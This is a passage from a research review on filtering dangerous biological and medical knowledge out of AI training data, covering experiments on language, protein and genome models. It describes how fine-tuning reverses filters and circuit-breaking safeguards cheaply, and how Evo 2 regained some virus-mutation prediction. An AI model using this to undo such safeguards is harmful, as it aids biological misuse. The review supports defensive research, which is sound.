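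The researchers therefore made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. For the second, they gave the model only the question and measured the probability it assigned to each of the four answers separately, adjusting for length. This removes any clue that comes from comparing the answers, but it works for only 1,076 of the original questions, since some have answers such as "all of the above".

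The unfiltered model scored 73% on the guessable questions and 43% on the others, so the shortcuts clearly mattered. But the strong filter lowered the score on the guessable questions by 24 percentage points, and on the others by only about 8. If guessing required no biology, removing biology should not have lowered the score so much. Some of these questions probably have one answer that a model trained on biology can recognise as a true statement, regardless of the question. If so, the stricter version, which drops the guessable questions, also drops some that test real knowledge, and so understates the filter's effect.

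Filtering could also have lowered scores by removing exam-like text, leaving the models less familiar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them remained almost ten points.

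### What the models lost and kept

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page for the released baseline model, lists results for most of the models the team released, and the table shows five of them. The lightest filter discards a flagged document only if the classifier rates it at least 50% likely to be relevant, which removes 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The last row shows a safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues added after ordinary training.

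| Model | WMDP biology, 868 questions | WMDP biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Lightest filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 54.1% |

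When the answers are scored separately, both main filters bring the model down to about the 25% expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models still score 9 or 10 points above chance. It is hard to say whether this reflects remaining knowledge or better-than-random guessing. With 868 questions, luck can easily move a score by a point or two, so the difference between the weak and strong filters on this version means little.

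The lightest filter achieved about 60% of the strong filter's effect, averaged over the two versions of the test, while removing about a ninth as many pretraining documents. The most relevant documents thus account for most of the knowledge. The rest seems to be spread over a much larger number of documents that mention the subject in passing, and a developer who wants to remove that as well has to discard many documents about unrelated subjects such as basketball.

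Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain in the four-test average comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores on that test are erratic; the unfiltered model scored 63% after the first phase of training and 47% after the second. Without that test, the averages are 59.0% with no filter, 59.2% with the weak filter and 58.3% with the strong one.

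Based on these results, O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering too little is a more common mistake than filtering too much. That is reasonable for knowledge in general, but less certain for subjects next to the forget domain, where domain adaptation theory predicts the damage. They tested high-school and college biology separately and report only minor effects. But they left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the knowledge they were trying to remove, so the test doesn't cover the subjects of the people who would have the most to lose from this filter, such as virology students and vaccine researchers.

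### How much retraining the filter withstands

Circuit breaking, the safeguard in the last row of the table, fine-tunes a finished model so that its internal processing is scrambled when the forbidden subject comes up. O'Brien and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found it the most resistant of the safeguards added after training. Before any attack, it does better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and somewhat worse on the other version. If a developer kept the model on its own servers, these scores would give no strong reason to prefer filtering.

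The difference appears once someone can alter the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model further on the labelled papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, compared with 3,000 steps in the longest comparable attack they found in earlier work. The score of the model with circuit breaking soon returned to that of an unprotected one. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, so a company could remove this safeguard by accident while adapting the model to its own documents.

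Training on Wikipedia did not raise the filtered models' scores. Training on the labelled papers did, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the models were still noticeably worse than the baseline afterward. They call this resistance rather than robustness because they do not expect any filter to withstand an unlimited amount of good data. They hope it is enough against people who have little data.

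The attack was demanding because the test's questions came from the same collection of papers. In the conference version, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with 80,000 documents that the filter had removed, choosing those the classifier rated most relevant. These restored less than the labelled papers did, especially when the answers were scored separately. The researchers add that an attacker with everything the filter had removed would probably do better. The 80,000 documents contained 150 million tokens, while the discarded web pages contained about 42 billion if they were of average length.

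Even the longest attack costs little money, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one full run took about 10 hours on a single high-end chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. They conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a language model. In their own experiments with protein models, recovering the filtered capability was also cheap.

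This estimate assumes the attack closed the gap completely, but O'Brien and colleagues report that some of it remained. The difference hardly matters for the argument, because ten times as much training would still cost only about $500. O'Brien and colleagues largely agree about the computing, writing that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

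O'Brien and colleagues hope that the data needed for an attack will be hard to get. Making the WMDP tests and their collections of papers cost over $200,000, and they think that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble than the WMDP papers, which were chosen to be fairly harmless. But nobody has measured how good the material needs to be.

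The two groups therefore disagree less about the facts than about which obstacle counts. The filter probably hinders an amateur who has a computer and no idea which papers matter, but it would hardly slow a well-funded group with its own biologists. With an open-weight model, one skilled person could also restore the knowledge and publish the altered model, and everyone else could then use it without repeating the work.

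The amount of training needed to undo filtering also depends on what counts as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. After further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the models could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. That is roughly one three-thousandth of the tokens used in the attack on the biology models. The medical models were smaller, which may explain part of the difference. But predicting medical prose also depends heavily on vocabulary and style, which a model can presumably learn much faster than the facts needed to pass an exam.

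In the largest model, filtering single tokens instead of whole documents roughly doubled the number of training tokens needed to undo the filter. Glarou and Jaggi raised the number to about 2 million by regularly training the model during pretraining to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. That is 20 times as many as the document filter alone required, and the method had little effect on the model's performance on general text. Still, 2 million tokens is not much of an obstacle to anyone with a collection of medical papers.

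### An open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplies it. They had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the labelled papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory, that other people would find hard without the abstract, and that anyone could answer easily with it.

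The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were in the prompt. The researchers suggest that a small gap remains because the best answers combine information from the abstracts with knowledge from training.

This limits the misuse claim, but the test is also easier than it sounds. If anyone can answer the questions after reading the abstract, a person who has found the right abstract doesn't need a model. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which a person could use directly. A model would be much more useful to an attacker if it could find dozens of papers, identify what they leave out and combine them into something that works. Background knowledge probably matters more for that than for answering a question about one paragraph, so a filter might hinder the harder task more.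 But a model that reasons well and can search the web could look up each fact it lacks. The open-book test doesn't show which effect is larger.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model closed this gap at first, and the combined model did badly even when it was given the answer. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the labelled papers and then supplied the abstracts, every combination of safeguards failed. The two defences therefore gave an open-weight model little protection against someone willing to both fine-tune it and supply the relevant text.

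O'Brien and colleagues propose a use for this finding. A developer could train a filtered model, keep it on its own servers, and connect it to a database of dual-use papers only for users it trusts. A vaccine researcher would then get nearly all the help that an unfiltered model offers, while an anonymous user would not. The developer would have to strictly control what else the model can read, because many of the same papers can be found through a web search.

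### Anthropic's 33 percent

Anthropic's experiment covered a broader set of weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every document in a pretraining collection and removed those above a threshold. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. They drew the filtered data from a larger initial pool to keep the number of examples equal.

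Their headline result is that filtering reduced performance on dangerous questions by 33%. The questions came from WMDP, and accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or 2.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues compare how far each model scores above the 25% that guessing would earn:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model keeps 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance, and the missing 33% is the reduction they report.

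This is a sensible measure, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in every 100 and the filtered model about 8. Filtering therefore removed a third of the knowledge, but the unfiltered model had very little. The percentage depends heavily on that starting point. If the unfiltered model had scored 70%, the same fall of 2.9 points would have been a reduction of only 6%.

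The small numbers also make the result less precise than it looks. Chen and colleagues report an error of plus or minus 0.4 points on each accuracy. If these are standard errors, the 33% reduction could easily be 28% or 39%. Both models score well below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer.

On the same scale, the biology filters look stronger than Anthropic's. On the 868 questions, the strong filter removed 42% of the model's advantage over chance and the weak filter removed 50%. When the answers were scored separately, the strong filter removed all of the advantage and the weak filter removed 84%. These figures are not strictly comparable with Anthropic's, since the models, the questions and the range of weapons differ. But they fit the idea that a filter removes more of this advantage if it also flags many harmless documents.

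At the filtering threshold they chose, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or harmless chemistry and biology. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in chemistry and biology. This is direct evidence that a filter's side effects fall on neighbouring subjects, which O'Brien and colleagues' general averages could not show.

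The most useful finding for other developers may be that adding a second classifier made a filter worse. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had language models write dangerous and harmless examples. The best classifier on these examples was a large model that followed written instructions about what to flag, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples came second. The large model needed too much compute to run on every document, so they tried it as a second stage after the small one. The two-stage filter slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions, while the small classifier alone lowered it.

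They attribute this to distribution shift. Real web documents differ from the examples written by language models, and the classifier that did best on those examples was not the best on real documents. A developer who relied on the classifier scores would have picked the wrong filter and found out only by training a model, which few developers can afford to do many times.

Chen and colleagues did not test how well the filter's effect holds up after fine-tuning or when a prompt supplies the missing information. They list both as questions for later work.

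### From test scores to real danger

WMDP measures a model's knowledge of certain facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that doing harm with biology may also require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools over many steps. A low score therefore shows that the filter prevented some learning, which is a necessary first step, but not how much harder an attack has become.

Scores on the test can also change for reasons unrelated to useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the labelled papers with the facts changed, then trained filtered models on the result. They expected this to make the models even less capable, but it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. A rise of a few points after an attack is therefore weak evidence that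 the attacker has gained anything.

Another limit is that the models were not very capable. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test, to save computing for other experiments. On the stricter 868 questions it scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 65%. Even the unfiltered model is little cause for worry, so the experiment compares two harmless models. A more capable model might infer more of the removed material from the rest of biology, which would make filtering less effective. It might also learn more from the removed papers if they were left in, which would make filtering matter more. Results from models with 6.9 billion parameters can't show which effect would be stronger in the much larger models now in use.

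The durability result is better evidence of how dangerous a model is than any single score. Fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that a model has but doesn't show. If a model still does badly after thousands of steps of fine-tuning on relevant papers, it most likely never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could use such tests to argue that a model can't help with a weapon, which is a stronger argument than that it usually refuses. But the argument covers only what the model itself knows, and the open-book test shows that this may matter little once the model can search.

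Neither experiment tested whether a filtered model can recognise a dangerous request. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released could not be tested for this, because they had no training in conversation or refusal. According to EleutherAI, they do not follow instructions and often repeat themselves. A developer building a product on such a model would have to add that training, which would include teaching the model to refuse questions about a subject it had hardly read about. EleutherAI lists this kind of training as possible future work. Researchers could then test recognition by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same refusal training and asking both for help with a dangerous task described in innocent terms.

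## Filtering single tokens and confining knowledge to removable parts

A filter that discards whole documents also discards the harmless text in them. Researchers have tried more precise methods, either removing single tokens or training on everything and storing what the model learns about a dangerous subject in parts the developer can delete. Both methods remove a subject from small models with little damage to general ability. There is much weaker evidence that the subject stays removed once an attacker can retrain the model.

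### What document filters waste

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology, the closest subject. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject because the models they could afford to train were too weak to show dangerous abilities. Their definition of medicine covered symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology, but not public health, psychology or non-medical genetics.

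The document classifier flagged 18% of a collection of educational web pages. Only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so a document filter would discard the other half for no benefit. It would also miss medical tokens on many other pages, because about 77% of all the pages contained some. One page about hydroponic farming, for instance, mentions illnesses from E. coli and salmonella in passing, and a document filter could remove those mentions only by discarding the whole page.

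A model can learn a subject from many passing mentions of it. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

### How a token filter works

The filter first needs labels, since nobody has marked which tokens on the web are medical. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used a second language model to pick out the medical features from their descriptions, and about 600 passed a quality check. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it unusually strongly. A neighbouring token is also labelled medical if at least one of the features responds to it at all, and this step repeats until no more tokens are added. This lets the filter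 catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

Running this procedure on an entire training collection would take too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier. Whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computing depends on the words on both sides of it, so the classifier combines a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left. Small models of this kind, trained partly on medical papers, matched the labels better than a larger general-purpose model.

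The developer can then either mask the loss on a flagged token or remove the token. With loss masking, the model still reads the token, but training ignores how well the model predicted it. With removal, training also ignores that prediction, and the model reads a placeholder instead of the token. If "warfarin" is masked in the sentence "She took warfarin for the clot and went home," the model still reads the word while it learns to predict "went home", so it may still pick up something about the word. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

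Rathi and Radford compared token masking with document filtering in models of 521 million parameters, removing from 3% to 50% of the tokens. When the two methods reduced the models' performance in medicine equally, token masking reduced their performance in biology less.

### Compute slowdown

A rise in prediction loss is hard to interpret on its own, so Rathi and Radford converted it into computing:

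compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the forget domain

A slowdown of 10 means that the developer used ten times as much compute as necessary to reach that level of medical ability. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the training data increased in proportion. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods, reaching about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal at the largest size.

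When data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest model in the series, so that figure seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the trained models. Using the smallest model for the comparison instead would still give a slowdown of nearly 900.

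The ratio may also overstate how much of a difference a user would notice. Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute.

### Exam scores and invented answers

Loss masking acts directly on prediction loss, which gives it an unfair advantage on that measure. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on exam questions. Filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering again lowered scores in the neighbouring subject, biology, though only slightly, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

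These models had little medical knowledge to lose, though. Rathi and Radford chose educational web pages because even their largest models did badly on medical tests when trained on ordinary web text with nothing removed.

They also asked the models common health questions and had another language model judge the answers. The token-filtered models answered correctly between a tenth and a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model. Many of their answers were repetitive or incoherent, but some read well and were false. When asked how adults get botulism, one model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, filtered models compared temperatures, as if "cold" meant chilly weather.

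Nobody could use such answers to do skilled harm, so they support the misuse claim. But they count against the predictability claim, because a patient who believed one would be worse off than if the model had refused to answer.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

The experiments on dangerous biology left open whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it has hardly read about. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests normally, then trying new questions of both kinds.

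The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. It rarely refused ordinary requests in a variant where the models only had to produce a special refusal marker, so the unwanted refusals may come partly from how it learned to word a refusal.

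The success of token removal is unexpected because models trained on less toxic text tend to be worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that toxic text uses words that also appear in harmless text, so recognising it requires knowing how people use those words. A model may be able to recognise a removed subject, however, just by noticing that the words are unfamiliar.

To check this, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as models grew. But in small models, token filtering made it much harder to separate neurology from infectious disease. A developer probably could not teach such a model to answer questions about one removed subject and refuse questions about another.

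The explanation fits token removal better than document filtering. A document-filtered model has still trained on scattered medical tokens, so medicine is only partly unfamiliar to it and may be harder for it to distinguish from familiar topics. Rathi and Radford did not test this idea.

The health questions were also openly medical, so the experiment does not show whether a filtered model would recognise a dangerous request phrased in everyday language, with no unfamiliar words to signal the danger.

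### When the labels are wrong

Even the best token classifier disagreed with about 11% of the labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped more of its decisions at random, the first few extra errors made filtering much less effective, and later ones had less effect.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging more text. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. But stricter filters made models of a given size worse at everything.

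Training token classifiers on crude labels, with every token given the label of its sentence or document, made the filters only slightly worse. A strong token classifier trained on a weak one's output did better than the weak one, but a strong document classifier trained the same way did worse than the weak one it learned from. Leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective.

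There are two reasons for caution about larger models. The labels came from language models far more capable than the ones Rathi and Radford trained, but a developer training the most capable model would have no stronger model to supply labels. The classifier also identifies text about medicine, which may not be the same as text that makes a model better at medicine.

### Choosing where a model stores a subject

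Gradient routing deals with missed labels in another way. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight in the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, blocked some of these changes so that chosen data updated only chosen parts of the network. After training, the developer can delete those parts and what they store.

A filter could use the same labels, so routing is worth using only if it also handles examples that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues found that it does. In one model, they routed the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal state. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this absorption, and it happens because once part of a network specialises in a subject, related examples tend to update that part too.

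Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the effect in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest was tiny.

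In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did at the same level of general knowledge, but it needed about 5–6% more compute to reach that level.

### GRAM and its sixteen configurations

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else must train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used gradient routing to get both sets of abilities from one training run. They call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

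GRAM adds small groups of neurons, called modules, to every layer of the network, with one module for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on virology, it makes predictions with both its general weights and the virology module. This training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the general weights. When the model trains on general text, a random module is sometimes switched on, so that general ability does not depend on which modules are present. The developer later keeps or deletes each module.

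The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject supplied about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 configurations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each.

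Roland and colleagues directly compared filtered models with five of these configurations, one with no modules and four with a single module each. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects, using a fifth of the training compute. They also switched on all four modules together, a combination the model had never trained with, and its performance on virology did not drop.

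They report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the loss equals the ordinary model's at the end of training, and 0.5 means it equals that model's loss halfway through. The ratio is not comparable with compute slowdown, which uses smaller models that completed their training.

GRAM's advantage over filtering appeared when labels were missing. With only half of the data labelled, deleting GRAM's modules left a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for a filter that treated unlabelled text as harmless. GRAM's general ability was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. However, the labels were missing at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text. If it missed every virology paper written in an unusual style, the module might fail to absorb those papers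 because no similar ones were labelled.

A simpler method did nearly as well when all the labels were correct. It trains a model on filtered data, then uses a fine-tuning technique called LoRA to add a small set of extra weights for each subject. The method fell behind when Roland and colleagues combined several subjects, and it removed no more than filtering did when half of the labels were missing.

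### What separation costs

GRAM has a setting for how often the general weights learn from dual-use text, and researchers can vary it to measure the downside of isolation. Roland and colleagues treated four story topics as the subjects to isolate in a small model trained on children's stories.

| How often general weights learn from the special topics | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
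|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

The results are compute ratios, so a developer wants them to be high in the first two columns and low in the last. Letting the general weights learn from everything improved the model on all the other stories, but the model also retained more knowledge of the removed topics after deletion. Although these topics are as unrelated to danger as possible, the data on them still taught the model something useful for other stories.

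Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that subjects that overlap heavily with general knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method. The size of the subject may also matter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests, based on research so far, that filtering out a whole field of science gives durable protection but filtering out a niche scientific topic does not. The knowledge specific to one weapon is much narrower than a whole field such as medicine or virology.

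Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and tested the configuration that keeps only virology. On the other three subjects, the gap between GRAM and an ordinary model widened with size, as it did for filtering. They think this is because a small model's progress on any subject is mostly progress in general language, which it can learn from other text, while more of a large model's progress comes from learning the subject itself.

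Roland and colleagues note that larger models with a module deleted are still better at the removed subjects, in absolute terms, than smaller ones. The risk of misuse depends on how much help a model can give, and that could keep rising even while the gap grows.

Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. They don't know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its production models. GRAM also carries a security risk that filtering doesn't, because a developer who serves several configurations from one model must store the complete version, and anyone who steals it gets its knowledge of every subject.

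Roland and colleagues also posted their work on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked whether removing knowledge would still matter once models can work it out or learn it from a prompt. The reply was that the developer of a closed model can monitor what users enter, and that an attacker would first have to enter a lot of virology. That is a fair answer for a closed model, but the owner of a downloaded copy faces no monitoring and can also retrain it.

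### Training against the removed subject

In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi try to make it harder to restore removed knowledge by retraining. They first remove the most medical documents, which make up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that trains the model to get worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The ordinary steps repair much of the damage this does to other subjects.

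The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The unlearning method, RMU, scrambles a model's internal processing much as circuit breaking does. Glarou and Jaggi applied it on top of document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter and unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
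| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

DETER's advantage grows quickly with model size, but from a very low base. The 100,000 tokens that restored the largest document-filtered model are roughly 75,000 words, about the length of a novel. Even DETER's 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model.

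Estimates of how much fine-tuning it takes to recover removed knowledge vary widely between experiments. Rathi and Radford found that undoing token removal took about nine times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering at 1.8 billion parameters, whereas the table shows a factor of about two at 1 billion. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 to 92 million tokens to restore biology knowledge to filtered models. But each step of their attack used 260,000 biology tokens, and every filtered model in the table without DETER or unlearning needed fewer than that to recover, so they could not have detected a recovery that quick. Glarou and Jaggi chose the training settings that reached the target with the fewest tokens, which is closer to what a competent attacker would do.

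Findings on recovery and model size also conflict, and Maiwald and colleagues take up that question with protein models.

DETER seems to preserve biology knowledge better than either filter does. At the largest size, token filtering raised the loss on medical exam answers by 3.04 and on biology answers by 1.01, about a third as much. The ratio was also about a third for document filtering, but about a seventh for DETER. The similar ratios for the two filters do not support Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering is more selective. These results cover only one setting of each method, and the best setting for biology might be different.

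DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical exam questions had disappeared by the time Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on the largest model to about 16 million tokens, or 0.08% of its pretraining data.

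## Protein and genome models trained without viruses

Some AI models that biologists use are trained only on protein or genome sequences. They are much narrower than any language model but can still help someone misuse biology, so a few developers have left viruses out of the training data. This weakens a model's predictions about viruses and does little measurable harm elsewhere. However, anyone with a copy of one of the largest protein models tested so far could undo the omission for less than $100.

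### Why a narrow model can be dangerous

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model such as ESM-2 trains on tens of millions of these strings with some letters hidden, and learns to predict the hidden letters from the rest. Evolution mostly keeps sequences that work, so a model that predicts them well has learned something about which proteins function. To judge a mutation, a researcher hides that position and compares two of the model's probabilities:

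mutation score = log P(new amino acid) − log P(original amino acid)

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation would damage the protein. The model can produce these scores without training on any laboratory measurements.

Genome models work on DNA sequences, which are written in four letters. Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, has up to 40 billion parameters. It predicts the next letter in a sequence, so it can generate sequences as well as score them. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), it can design genomes as long as those of simple bacteria.

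These models can't plan or browse the web, so the autonomy claim fits them well. The misuse claim does not follow, because their one skill is dual-use. Knowing which mutations help a virus evade antibodies is useful both to a vaccine designer and to someone trying to make the virus more dangerous.

Researchers have already used AI to design working viruses. McPhillips (2026), in *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings*, reported that their genomes were unlike those of any known natural virus. The viruses were designed to infect bacteria, and Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, notes that the technique could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. A blogger with a background in such viruses, eukaryote (2026), argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* that the designs were less original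 than reported, because the researchers had fine-tuned the model on close relatives of the virus they wanted. This is a fair objection to calling the viruses new, but it is not very reassuring, because it means fine-tuning can direct a broad genome model toward one kind of virus.

*Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* argues that models trained to fill in hidden letters pose much less risk than models like Evo 2, because they predict single positions and don't write whole sequences. The two kinds of model do differ, but some models trained to fill in hidden letters can also design whole proteins. ESM3, a later protein model trained this way, designed a working fluorescent protein that was only 58% identical to its closest known relative, according to the review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*.

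### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 leave out

EvolutionaryScale released ESM3-open, a small open-weight version of its model ESM3. The company removed viral data from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals). They kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. The model predicted the excluded genomes badly, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

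Because nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2, we can't tell how much of this weakness comes from the exclusion. Viral proteins are hard to predict even for models that have trained on them. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, found that ESM models place viral proteins between well-predicted cellular proteins and randomly shuffled sequences.

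Most developers take no such precautions. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts the Evo series among a handful of biological design tools with any safeguards of this kind.

### Putting viruses back into Evo 2

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, then tested it on 12 others. A model that gave the four DNA letters equal odds would have a perplexity of 4. Evo 2 started at 3.83 on the unseen viruses, so it could barely predict them. Fine-tuning lowered its perplexity to 3.55. A control model, fine-tuned on bacteriophages, reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

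In the second test, the models had to identify spike protein mutations that help the Covid-19 virus evade antibodies. This virus was absent from all the training data. The original Evo 2 and the control did no better than chance. The model fine-tuned on human viruses ranked an evading mutation above an ordinary one 59% of the time, compared with 80% for EVEscape, a tool built for this task.

Fine-tuning therefore restored only a little ability. Black and colleagues shortened the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once and did not test how well it writes sequences, so they may have underestimated what an attacker could recover. The result for EVEscape also shows that leaving viruses out of one broad model's training data does not stop people from using narrower tools that predict the same thing better.

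In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also used Evo 2 and found that fine-tuning quickly restored some excluded knowledge, for example when the test species belonged to the same genus as those in the new data. Even without fine-tuning, a simple classifier could detect signs of dual-use knowledge in the filtered model's internal activity. A model can thus make useless predictions about viruses and still hold information that someone could extract.

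### The same model with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models from scratch on a collection of about 50 million protein sequences and on filtered versions of it, a comparison that is missing for Evo 2. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each filter removes everything that the narrower ones do.

| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
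|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The close relatives are non-viral proteins at least 30% identical to a viral one. For the 3-billion-parameter size, the researchers trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two widest filters.

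The researchers gave the models three tests. In the first, the models predicted hidden amino acids. In the second, they ranked mutations by their effects, and the researchers compared these rankings with laboratory rankings using a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the third, a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to predict which amino acids touch when the protein folds. Only pairs at least 24 positions apart counted.

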